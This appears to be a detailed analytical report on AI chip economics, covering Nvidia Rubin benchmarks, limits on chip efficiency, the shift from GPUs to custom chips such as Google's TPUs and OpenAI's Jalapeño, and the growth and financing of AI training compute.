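Nvidia's headline speedup is "up to 2x", but only one of the seven tests came close, with DeepSeek-V3's training time falling from 8.03 minutes to 4.14. The geometric mean speedup across all seven was about 1.55x. If the two generations are a year apart, performance is doubling every 19 months, which is faster than Moore's law but slower than Huang's law.

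Rubin could still get faster as programmers adapt their software to the new chip. Dally said that in one series of MLPerf tests, the H100 became 2.5 to 3 times as fast in six months on the same hardware. But the training comparison is per GPU, so it does not show how much Rubin gained per dollar or per watt.

DeepSeek-V3 was the only test to use a thousand GPUs, so the speed of communication between them probably mattered more in that test. Engineers can divide training among GPUs by giving each one different examples, different layers or a slice of the same matrix, but the GPUs always have to exchange results constantly. Rubin's links within a cabinet carry 3.6 terabytes per second for each GPU, compared with 1.8 for the B200. When Nvidia went from 256 to 1,024 Rubin GPUs, training time fell from 16 minutes to just over 4, so the GPUs lost only about 3% of their efficiency.

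Rubin did somewhat better when running finished models. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that in September a system of 72 Rubin GPUs was 95% faster than GB300. Nvidia claims much more for AI agents. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, gives Rubin more than ten times the output per watt on Kimi K3, a large open model:

Rubin: 41,414 tokens per second / 100.9 kW = 410 per kW

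GB300: 2,210 tokens per second / 60 kW = 37 per kW

The ratio is 11, but Rubin handled 1,024 requests at once and GB300 only 48, because Nvidia chose settings at which each user received at least 50 tokens per second. A system running near its maximum speed per user can serve only a few users at a time, and its output per watt falls sharply. A faster system can still serve many users at the same setting. The comparison is useful for a company that needs exactly this response speed, but it greatly overstates the general gain in efficiency. MLCommons had not yet verified the Rubin result when Nvidia published it.

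### Dettmers and Fu on whether GPUs have stopped improving

In December 2025, Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who helped develop methods for running models on 4-bit numbers, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that GPUs had essentially stopped improving. Dettmers (2025) held that their performance per dollar had peaked around 2018, and that chipmakers had since added features that could each raise performance only once, such as 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, faster memory, and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He thought the remaining options were trade-offs that save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse. He expected better ways of connecting GPUs within a cabinet to help for only another year or two.

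Dettmers recalled in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) that Nvidia built findings from his research on short number formats into Blackwell. He moved to another field in 2024, partly because he saw diminishing returns in efficiency research.

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who also works on GPU software at Together AI, replied the same month that the industry was far from fully using the chips it already had. Recent training runs had reached only about 20% of the hardware's peak speed, and systems that run finished models often reached less. Fu also noted that the leading models of 2025 were trained on older, smaller clusters of GPUs, so the effects of Blackwell had yet to appear.

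Much of the disagreement is over what counts as an improvement. Dettmers discounts every gain that engineers cannot repeat, and by Dally's breakdown such gains make up most of Huang's law. But a technology can keep improving through one-time changes if engineers keep finding new ones. The evidence that they will is mixed. Dally agreed in 2026 that the easy steps are over and that better manufacturing brings diminishing returns, but he thought there was room for several more doublings.

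The following year's results count against the strong version of Dettmers's claim, because Rubin trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast per GPU as its predecessor, a substantial gain for one generation. The results fit his narrower claim better, since the largest gain came in the test with the most GPUs, where better connections help most. Rubin's effect on price-performance is still unclear, because the growth Epoch AI measured since 2023 came mostly from Blackwell, whose 4-bit numbers Dettmers lists among the features that can improve performance only once.

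Fu's argument about unused capacity has held up well. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Nvidia's software changes alone made some models run up to 1.6 times as fast between two rounds of MLPerf in 2026. But this source of growth has a limit too. Epoch AI estimates that chips usually run at 20 to 70% of their peak speed during training, so a company that starts at 20% can speed up its training only about 3.5-fold before it reaches the top of that range.

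One reader of Dettmers's essay objected that it ignored analogue chips, which calculate with continuous electrical signals and might use far less energy. Such chips would replace the GPU rather than improve it. Dally considers computing without silicon uncompetitive so far.

### Physical limits on energy per operation

Thermodynamics sets a minimum for the energy that a computer needs to erase one bit of information, called the Landauer limit. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, it is

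*E* = *kT* ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

where *k* is the Boltzmann constant and *T* the temperature. Nvidia's researchers built a small test chip that did 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, or about 10⁻¹⁴ joules for each. Even if every operation erased a hundred bits, that is still some 36,000 times the minimum.

Ordinary silicon chips cannot get close to the Landauer limit. Their transistors need much more energy than this to switch reliably, charging the wires between them takes additional energy, and some current always leaks. In 2023, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI used these three losses to estimate a practical limit of about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time and 49 times that of Nvidia's test chip. Such estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about future transistors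 and wires, so the true limit could be several times higher or lower.

The test chip set its efficiency record at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its range, where it runs at 152 MHz, compared with 1,760 MHz at full voltage. A company that ran its chips this way would need about twelve times as many to do the same work in the same time. Most buyers would find that too expensive, so they are likely to reach an economic limit on efficiency before the physical one.

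A 200-fold improvement is 7.6 doublings. Epoch AI measured one doubling every three years for 32-bit arithmetic, and at that rate chips would reach the practical limit around 2046. Dally's figures imply a doubling every 14 months, which would move the date to 2032. But much of the gain in his figures came from using shorter numbers, and the estimate of the limit already assumes four bits. The 2040s are therefore more plausible for silicon chips that stay at four bits.

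## Standard and custom chips, and Google's TPU

Nvidia's GPUs are standard chips, sold to many customers for many uses, but several of its largest customers now design custom AI chips, each built for a single customer or task. The Japanese engineer Tsugio Makimoto argued that the chip industry swings between standard and custom chips about every ten years. In 2026 custom chips make up roughly a quarter of new AI hardware, and their share is growing. A simple economic model of when a custom design pays for itself explains the shift toward custom chips better than a fixed ten-year cycle does.

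### Makimoto's wave

Makimoto ran a chip factory for Hitachi until February 1987, when the company moved him to a smaller one because his was losing money. He recalled in *Makimoto's Wave* that he spent some time there asking why the chip market fluctuated so violently. Manufacturers had just produced far too many memory chips, a standard product, and start-ups such as LSI Logic were beginning to sell custom designs. He concluded that the industry switched between standard and custom chips about every ten years, so a full cycle would take twenty. The journalist David Manners published the idea in 1991 and named it Makimoto's wave.

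Makimoto (2013), in *Implications of Makimoto's Wave*, extended the pattern to 2027:

| Years | Direction | Leading products |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1967 | standard | interchangeable transistors |
| 1967–1977 | custom | chips for calculators and watches |
| 1977–1987 | standard | microprocessors and memory |
| 1987–1997 | custom | application-specific chips |
| 1997–2007 | standard | chips that customers program themselves |
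| 2007–2017 | custom | processors for particular phones and tablets |
| 2017–2027 | standard | "highly flexible" chips |

He compared the industry to a pendulum, because customers want things that conflict. A custom chip is faster, uses less power, costs less per unit and sets a product apart from its competitors. A standard chip costs less up front, gets a product to market sooner and is easier to adapt. When the industry has gone far in one direction, customers start to miss the advantages of the other. New technology also drives the swings, since better design software makes custom chips easier to produce and new kinds of programmable chip make them less necessary.

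To keep yields up, manufacturers in the early 1970s made each calculator chip as small as possible by including only the circuits that the calculator needed. As companies put chips into more products, designing a new chip for each one took too long and cost too much for products that sold in small numbers. A microprocessor cost more per unit because it had circuits that any one product left unused, but the customer only had to write a program for it. In the late 1980s, new design methods made custom chips cheaper, and from the late 1990s many customers switched to field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits they could configure after manufacture.

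The evidence for a regular wave is thin. Makimoto fitted the pattern to three past decades, and start-ups making custom chips in the fourth were already in business when he proposed it, so the forecast for 1997 to 2007 was the only test. It did well, since programmable chips grew quickly in those years. But his labels describe the newest, growing products, not the whole market. PCs ran on standard microprocessors throughout the "custom" decade after 1987, when ordinary workstations were also replacing Lisp machines. In the mid-2000s Makimoto expected the alternation to end and standard and custom chips to coexist, but in 2013 he extended the wave.

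### Google's TPU

In 2013 Google estimated that if people used its voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data-centre capacity to run the neural networks that recognise speech, according to *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth, 2018). Instead of adding ordinary processors or GPUs, Google designed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip that could run only neural networks. Experts put the fixed cost at tens of millions of dollars. Google's engineers said that the gain in performance equalled seven years of Moore's law, or about 11-fold if performance doubles every two years.

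Google achieved most of this gain by leaving out circuits that other chips have. A general-purpose processor uses much of its area for caches, fast memories that hold data the program may need next, and for circuits that guess the next instruction. GPUs also have circuits for graphics. The first TPU, which Google began using in 2015, had none of these. It had a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers for 8-bit numbers. The network's weights stayed in the grid while the inputs passed from one multiplier to the next, so the chip could fetch an input once and use it 256 times. The first TPU could only run networks that were already trained, but the second generation, from 2017, could also train them.

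Thompson and Spanuth (2021) list four features that make a calculation suitable for a specialised chip: many parts can run in parallel, the work arrives in a regular pattern, it needs few memory accesses per operation, and it tolerates imprecise numbers. Neural networks have all four, at least when the chip processes many inputs together. Database calculations do not have all four, and an expert told Thompson and Spanuth that a database chip would be very useful but that the calculations are poorly suited to one.

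Google has since specialised further. Its eighth generation, which Vahdat introduced in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, comes in two versions, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference, which means running finished models. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* compares them:

| | TPU 8t (training) | TPU 8i (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed with 4-bit numbers, trillion operations per second | 12,600 | 10,100 |
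| Memory | 216 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 6,528 | 8,601 |
| Memory on the chip itself | 128 megabytes | 384 megabytes |

The TPU 8i is 20% slower at arithmetic but can read 64% more data per operation. That suits language models, because how fast they generate text depends mostly on memory bandwidth.

ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* describes the TPU 8t as about 2.8 times as powerful as the seventh generation. Much of that gain probably comes from using 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the seventh generation at 2.3 times the H100's speed with 8-bit numbers, or about 4,600 trillion operations per second. The TPU 8t's 4-bit speed is 2.7 times that. If the TPU 8t runs half as fast with 8-bit numbers, as is usual, it is only about 1.4 times as fast as the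 seventh generation at the same precision.

### Custom chips at Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI

Amazon designs the Trainium and Inferentia chips for its data centres, Microsoft designs the Maia series, and Meta designs the MTIA series. Epoch AI counts Amazon among the five largest designers, along with Nvidia, Google, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei. Most of these companies rely on a partner for part of the work. The most important is Broadcom, an American chip company that helps customers turn a design into a product and has it manufactured.

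OpenAI announced its first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. It wanted more computing capacity, lower costs and less dependence on Nvidia, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). OpenAI did the core design, and Broadcom helped. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* explains that the chip is only for inference. But OpenAI says it will work with all large language models, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Broadcom unveil first AI inference chip*. Broadcom was shipping the chip by September.

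First-generation chips are usually not competitive, but Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) judged the first-generation Jalapeño to be among the best in the industry. They tested it in OpenAI's laboratory at the company's invitation. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that the TPU 8i matches or surpasses Nvidia's Rubin, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, but Broadcom supplies the TPU 8i and has a commercial interest in promoting it.

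Some of these chips are no longer strictly custom. Google has begun selling TPUs to other companies, including at least a million to Anthropic. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* also names Meta as a large customer. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil Jalapeño, a custom chip built for LLM inference* reports that Microsoft is expected to buy 40% of OpenAI's chips.

### Shares of AI computing in 2026

According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had sold about half of all AI chips by the end of 2025, and these supplied more than 66% of the world's AI computing power. Google came second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google held computing power equivalent to about 5 million H100 GPUs, roughly a quarter of the world's total, mostly in TPUs.

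Custom chips gained ground in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* cites a forecast that servers with custom chips would make up 27.8% of AI server shipments for the year. It expected shipments of custom chips to grow by 44.6% and those of GPUs by 16.1%. If these growth rates apply to the same servers, the custom share in 2025 was

(27.8 / 1.446) / (27.8 / 1.446 + 72.2 / 1.161) = 24%

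so it rose by about four percentage points in a year. At that pace custom chips would overtake GPUs around 2030, but a single year's growth rates are a weak basis for such a forecast.

Servers differ in power, so computing capacity is a better measure. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s and twice the computing power shipped the quarter before. There is no matching figure for all manufacturers, but the earlier numbers allow a rough estimate. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were 25% of the total, the world had about 20 million at the end of 2025. New capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the industry would have added about 4 million in the last quarter of 2025 and about 8 million in the third quarter of 2026. TPUs would then make up about 25% of the new computing power, and Amazon's chips would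 raise the share of custom chips further.

All these figures have wide margins of error. Epoch AI says most of its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. It counts chips' theoretical peak speed, which can differ from the speed users get. Epoch AI cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed more information (*Changelog*, 2026).

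### Whether the GPU is a standard chip

Makimoto's extension is hard to judge because a data-centre GPU is both standard and specialised. Anyone can buy one and program it for weather forecasts or chemistry as well as AI. But it does a narrower range of work than an ordinary processor, and Thompson and Spanuth call it the most common type of specialised processor. Makimoto also mentions intermediate chips, such as the phone processors of Qualcomm, which sold one design to many companies in a single market.

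The GPU counts as a standard chip when the choice is between buying from Nvidia and designing a chip. By that definition, Makimoto's extension to 2027 was partly right, but if GPUs count as specialised, it was wrong for AI. He argued that chips would soon hold so many transistors that a custom design would be too expensive for many uses, so customers would accept a flexible chip with some unused circuits. Many did, and programmable GPUs became the main AI chip. But he expected the flexibility to come from combining processors with FPGAs, and from new memories that keep their data without power, and he did not mention GPUs. He also did not foresee how quickly custom chips would grow in the second half of the "standard" decade.

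The first half of the extension, which covered custom chips from 2007 to 2017, was barely a forecast. His main example was the processors Apple designed for the iPhone and iPad, which were already on sale when he wrote.

His argument about design costs explains who builds custom chips. Designing a chip is still too expensive for a company that needs 10,000 of them, but not for one that needs a million. Because a few very large buyers now account for much of the demand, the industry can move toward standard and custom chips at the same time.

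### How long a speed advantage lasts

A specialised chip starts with an advantage, but its speed stays the same while its rivals improve. If it is *s* times as fast as a general-purpose chip and new general-purpose chips improve by a fraction *g* each year, they catch up after

*t* = ln *s* / ln(1 + *g*)

years. A tenfold lead lasts 2.303 / 0.405 = 5.7 years if rivals improve by 50% a year, and 2.303 / 0.095 = 24 years if they improve by 10%. A twofold lead lasts 1.7 years in the first case and 7.3 in the second.

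Thompson and Spanuth use electric motors to show why this pace matters. In the 1910s, the Hamilton-Beach Company sold a universal home motor for $11.50 that could drive several hand-operated appliances, while a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35. The universal motor did not improve as quickly as computer chips later did. If it had, people might still be attaching one to all their appliances. Today each appliance has its own motor, from 4 watts in a hand-held fan to 1,400 watts in a blender.

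### Thompson and Spanuth's model

A lasting lead is still not worth having if the chip costs too much. Thompson and Spanuth therefore compare two ways of spending the same money: on one specialised chip, or on a series of general-purpose chips, each newer and faster than the last. If the owner replaces a general-purpose chip every *m* years, the money pays for

*T* = *m* × (price of specialised chip / price of general-purpose chip)

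years of general-purpose computing. The specialised chip is the better choice if it does at least as much work over that time, which requires

*s* ≥ ((1 + *g*)^*T* − 1) / (*T* × ln(1 + *g*))

The right-hand side is the average speed of the general-purpose chips over the *T* years, with their speed at the start set to 1.

The price of a specialised chip depends on how many the company makes. Thompson and Spanuth assume that either kind of chip costs $50 to manufacture. A general-purpose chip carries another $50 of fixed costs, while a specialised design has $30 million of fixed costs, spread over all the chips made. They set *m* at four years and assume equal profit margins. If a company makes 167,000 specialised chips, each costs $50 + $180 = $230, 2.3 times as much as a general-purpose chip, so *T* is 9.2 years. If general-purpose chips improve by 48% a year, their average speed over that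 period is about ten times their starting speed, so a specialised chip that starts with a tenfold speed advantage just breaks even.

These are their estimates of how many chips a company has to make:

| Speed advantage | Rivals improve 48% a year | Rivals improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10-fold | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2-fold | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The two rates come from the official American price index for microprocessors, for 2000 to 2004 and 2008 to 2013. The lower one is doubtful, since Byrne, Oliner and Sichel consider this index misleading. Thompson and Spanuth also cite a standard speed test on which processors improved by 22% a year after 2005. At that rate, a specialised chip with a tenfold advantage breaks even at about 74,000 chips. Specialising still became much easier, but the break-even number fell by a factor of about two instead of six.

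At 8% a year and 27,000 chips, each specialised chip in the model costs $1,161 and *T* is 46 years, longer than anyone keeps a chip. The model's comparison makes sense for a person who needs one computer at a time, but a data centre can spend $1,161 on eleven or twelve general-purpose chips at once. A tenfold advantage is then worth paying for only if the specialised chip costs less than ten times as much, which it does once the company makes about 32,000 chips. The pace of improvement does not affect this threshold, as long as the owner replaces both kinds equally often. For buyers like Google, volume therefore matters more than in the model, and the slowdown in ordinary processors matters less.

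### The 1980s and today's AI chips

The model explains the 1980s well because applying it to that period requires only prices, not the design costs used for 2018. The cheapest Symbolics Lisp machine of 1988 cost $36,000, 2.6 times the price of a $14,000 Sun workstation. With four years between replacements, *T* is 10.3 years. If workstations improved by 50% a year, the Lisp machine would have had to be 15 times as fast as the Sun to be worth its price. If they improved by 10% a year, 1.7 times as fast would have been enough. Symbolics machines were never close to 15 times as fast, so they were a poor purchase even for people who used only Lisp.

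Custom AI chips now compete mainly with GPUs rather than ordinary processors. According to Epoch AI, GPU price-performance improves by 32 to 49% a year. At those rates, a custom chip with twice the price-performance of GPUs keeps its lead for only 1.7 to 2.5 years. In this respect, a TPU designer is closer to Symbolics than to a designer in the slow-moving market that Thompson and Spanuth describe.

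Two things make up for it. One is volume, since 800,000 TPUs in a quarter is more than a hundred times the number of Lisp machines in use in 1988. The other is Nvidia's profit margin, which the model leaves out by assuming equal margins. Suppose Nvidia charges $32,000 for a GPU, and a large customer can get an equally fast chip through a partner for $16,000 after spending $1 billion on the design. The customer breaks even at 62,500 chips. Nvidia could remove much of the reason for such a chip by lowering its prices, so having one also helps Google and others negotiate.

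Thompson and Spanuth feared what they called a fragmenting cycle. As users left for specialised chips, fewer would pay for better general-purpose ones, so general-purpose chips would improve more slowly and more users would leave. This would leave people with small or unusual needs, such as scientists with rare calculations, in a "slow lane". Thompson and Spanuth also expected many specialised chips to use older, cheaper manufacturing processes.

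AI chips have turned out differently on this last point. TSMC manufactures the custom chips of all five companies as well as Nvidia's GPUs, and heise online reports that it apparently makes at least part of the eighth-generation TPUs with its "2 nm" process. Money from AI therefore helps pay for process generations that makers of ordinary processors can use too. However, AI companies compete with those makers for factory capacity and memory. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips raised memory prices for phones, cars and games consoles in 2025.

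### Changing model designs

A company that orders a custom chip risks needing different calculations by the time the chip arrives. In *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) explain that Google has had to adapt its chips as language models changed from dense designs, which use every weight for every token, to mixtures of experts, which use only some of the weights for each token. A chip with circuits fixed for dense models would have lost much of its value.

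Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, estimates how much stable work a specialised circuit needs. Suppose designers give a fraction *x* of a chip to circuits that are *R* times as efficient at the stable part of the work, and keep the rest programmable. If *S* is the share of work that keeps changing, the running time is

*time* = (1 − *S*) / (1 + (*R* − 1)*x*) + *S* / (1 − *x*)

With *R* = 10 and half of the work stable, the best choice is to specialise a sixth of the chip, which cuts the running time by 20%. As *S* rises, the best share shrinks, and it reaches zero when

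*S* = 1 − 1/*R*

A tenfold advantage therefore does not justify any specialised circuits once 90% of the work keeps changing, and at 95% the advantage must be more than twentyfold.

The formula depends heavily on the assumption that specialised circuits don't help with the changing part. This is too strict for AI, because nearly all recent model designs still consist mostly of matrix multiplication. Lu agrees that the TPU succeeded because Google built it around this general operation rather than one model. He also argues that "programmable" is a relative term. People once thought of graphics as a special case, but they came to regard GPUs as general-purpose when programs of that kind became common, and the same may happen with AI chips.

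Model designs that need much less matrix multiplication, or a very different balance between arithmetic and memory, could hurt custom chips. They would hurt GPUs too, but a GPU's owner could use it for something else. Splitting the TPU into two versions increases Google's risk, because a change in how models generate text could make the 8i a poor fit even if training stayed the same.

### Software tied to one vendor

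Rewriting software adds to the fixed cost of changing chips. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that it costs $11 per line, so moving a program of 100,000 lines costs about $1.1 million and moving one the size of Microsoft Office costs about $500 million. This cost has contributed to the failure of chips that are hard to program, such as the Cell processor, which IBM, Sony and Toshiba discontinued three years after it appeared in the PlayStation 3.

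Most AI researchers write for Nvidia's GPUs and its CUDA software. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts the published papers that mention each type of chip, and finds that Nvidia's rivals are mostly not catching up. The number of papers mentioning AMD's chips rose from 251 to 472 in a year, while the number mentioning TPUs fell by 7%, even though Google was installing more TPUs than ever. New methods therefore tend to appear first on GPUs, and someone has to adapt them before they run well on TPUs.

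Rewriting software is a modest obstacle for the largest companies, because a few programs account for most of their computing and they can afford the engineers to do it. At $11 a line, rewriting even a million lines costs far less than designing a chip. Smaller customers run more varied programs on fewer chips, so the cost of rewriting can easily outweigh the savings from a lower chip price. A company that has rewritten its software for TPUs also has less reason to go back when Nvidia brings out a better GPU, because switching back has the same cost.

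### AI tools for chip design

Makimoto expected design software to be one of the forces pushing the industry toward custom chips, and AI could make that force much stronger. OpenAI (2026) says that it took Jalapeño from design to production in nine months, and that its own models sped up the work. *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected* (Chen, 2026) had predicted in March 2026 that many projects would shrink to six to nine months, about a third of the usual time. Chen, an architect at the AI chip company Tenstorrent, reports that design problems that used to take weeks to fix now often take days.

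The nine months cover only part of the project. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Broadcom began shipping the chip in the summer of 2026, so the whole project took about two years. That is at the lower end of the two to three years that Hooker gives for developing a chip. It is very fast for a new team's first attempt, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the speed came from AI and how much from Broadcom's experience.

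In Thompson and Spanuth's model, the number of chips needed to break even is proportional to the fixed cost. If AI cut that cost by two-thirds, a custom chip with a tenfold advantage would break even at 56,000 chips instead of 167,000 when standard chips improve by 48% a year, and at 9,000 instead of 27,000 when they improve by 8%. Many more companies could then afford a chip of their own. But part of the fixed cost is for masks and test wafers, and better design tools would reduce that part only if they prevented mistakes.

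Shorter projects also reduce the risk that models will change before a chip is ready. A team that needs three years has to guess which models people will use by then, whereas a team that needs one year can look at models already in development. AI that writes code would also make it cheaper to move software between chips, making it easier for customers to leave Nvidia but also to return. Nvidia can use the same design tools, though, and if they help it improve its GPUs faster, each custom chip will keep its lead for less time.

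## The growth of computing used to train AI models

AI chips do more computing per dollar every year, but AI companies have increased their use of computing much faster. The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Roughly a quarter of this growth came from better chips, and the rest came from using more chips and running them for longer. How long the growth can last therefore depends mostly on money, electricity and the supply of chips and memory.

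### How researchers estimate training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. When researchers know the hardware, they multiply

training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation

where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. When they know the design of the model, they can count its operations instead. A language model does about one multiplication and one addition per weight for every token it reads. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations again, so

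training compute = 6 × weights × tokens

OpenAI (2018), in *AI and compute*, tried both methods on AlexNet, the image network of 2012, assuming that its two GPUs ran for 5.5 days at 33% of their peak speed:

from the hardware: 2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 475,200 seconds × 0.33 = 5.0 × 10¹⁷

from the model: 6 × 0.75 × 10⁹ × 1.2 million images × 90 passes = 4.9 × 10¹⁷

The two results are unusually close, since OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. Estimates can also be far off. In 2021, in a post and the comments below it, three people estimated the computing used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, and their highest figure was 40 times the lowest. They disagreed about how many copies of the program DeepMind had trained, and one had confused single chips with boards that hold several.

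Estimates for the newest models are even less reliable, because companies disclose less about them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that estimates for the largest recent training runs are mostly informal guesses, and that growth between 2022 and 2024 could have been from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year. Some guesses may also be based on earlier trends, which would make growth look steadier than it was.

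Errors in individual estimates affect the growth rate less over longer periods. If a trend covers six years and the last estimate is wrong by a factor of three, a growth rate of 5 times a year becomes between 4.2 and 6 times. Epoch AI gives almost the same range, 4 to 6 times a year. These figures normally cover only the final training run, and Epoch AI counts the preparatory experiments separately.

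### From a 3.4-month doubling to fivefold a year

OpenAI's 2018 analysis made the growth of training compute widely known. It found that compute had increased 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months, whereas Moore's law, with a two-year doubling time, would have given a 7-fold increase. An earlier version, which AI Impacts quotes, gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and compared it with 18 months for Moore's law.

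That pace could not have lasted long. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs cost a few million dollars and that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, and concluded that absolute limits were far away. But spending that starts at $5 million and grows tenfold a year reaches $1 trillion in 5.3 years.

The trend broke almost immediately. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found less than one doubling of training compute in the three years after OpenAI's post, compared with about ten in the three years before. To continue the trend, someone would have had to train a model with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

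*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) explained much of the disagreement with a larger set of 123 systems. Around 2015, a few companies started training models 10 to 100 times as large as everyone else's, beginning with DeepMind's Go programs. One of these, AlphaGo Zero, used far more compute than its contemporaries, and GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero three years later. OpenAI's data ended near this outlier, which made its trend line too steep, and Lyzhov's data began there, which made the line too flat.

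| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, all models | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5-fold |
| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
| Lyzhov, largest models | 2018–2021 | more than 3 years | less than 1.3-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary models | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest models | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |
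| Epoch AI, leading language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5-fold |

Sevilla and colleagues sorted models into "ordinary" and "largest" partly by intuition, and said they were not confident in the distinction. They based their slower growth rate for the largest models on only 16 models. After adding many newer models, Epoch AI recommended a figure of 4 to 5 times a year, which suggests that the slower rate was temporary. Epoch AI also finds growth of 4.4 times a year for the whole period since 2010. The fast trend has therefore lasted about fifteen years, although OpenAI's version of it stopped holding within months.

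### More chips, longer runs and better chips

Epoch AI found that, since 2018, the number of chips in a leading training run has risen 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth in training compute, longer runs for a third and faster chips for just over a quarter. Among the five largest models at any time, the share from more chips was higher, at about 48%. Chip utilisation may also have improved by about 10% a year, but only 22 models had usable figures.

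Longer runs cannot contribute for much longer. A company that wants to release a model on a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better chips and methods. Epoch AI assumes that chips improve 1.35-fold a year and methods 3-fold, so starting a year later makes each month of training about 4.05 times as productive. In a simple version of the calculation, the value of a run of *T* years is

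value = *T* / 4.05^*T*

which is highest when

*T* = 1 / ln 4.05 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

This equals Epoch AI's central estimate. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times as long each year and should reach the limit around 2027, or possibly as late as 2029.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that training compute would grow 3.2-fold a year instead of 4.8-fold if training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed. Compute would then double about every seven months instead of every five. Companies could make up the difference by using more chips, if enough were available.

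### How much of the growth companies pay for

A faster chip often costs more, so the better measure here is price-performance, which has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. If training compute grows fivefold, spending has to grow by

5 / 1.49 = 3.4 times a year

Epoch AI reports that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, very close to the rate implied by fivefold annual growth in training compute and recent gains in chip price-performance. The agreement is partly luck, because the growth in compute is measured from 2020 and the gains in price-performance only from 2023. Over a longer period, Epoch AI finds that price-performance improved more slowly, by 32% a year. At that rate, spending would have to grow 3.8-fold a year. Depending on which rate is used, better price-performance accounts for only a sixth to a quarter of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale.

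Under Moore's law, a customer could get 5.7 times as many transistors after five years without spending more. An AI company that keeps to the current trend needs 3,125 times as much training compute after five years. Each dollar buys 7.3 times as much computing by then, so the company has to spend about 425 times as much money. The chip industry's own costs also rose steeply under Moore's law, but growing sales covered them.

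### Whether the money can keep growing

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% in a year. They plan to spend $720 to 740 billion in the full year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts US investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4% of US economic output in early 2026, double its earlier share. If that investment grew 70% a year and the economy grew 5%, the share would reach 10% by the spring of 2030. Growth at this pace can hardly continue far into the 2030s.

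Companies may have trouble paying for it sooner. Epoch AI compared investment with operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests, for those four companies and Oracle. Investment was growing 70% a year and cash flow 23%, so investment was due to overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point, while Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon had $1.2 billion left after investment in the year to March, down from about $26 billion a year earlier.

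A company that crosses this line has to use savings, borrow or sell shares. It can still be profitable, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its working life. FactSet (2026) describes all five companies as relying more on outside finance, and The Decoder reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, raised $85 billion by selling shares. Investors have been willing to pay so far. After a case study of Anthropic in August, Epoch AI judged that financing was unlikely to be the first thing to hold back the largest AI companies.

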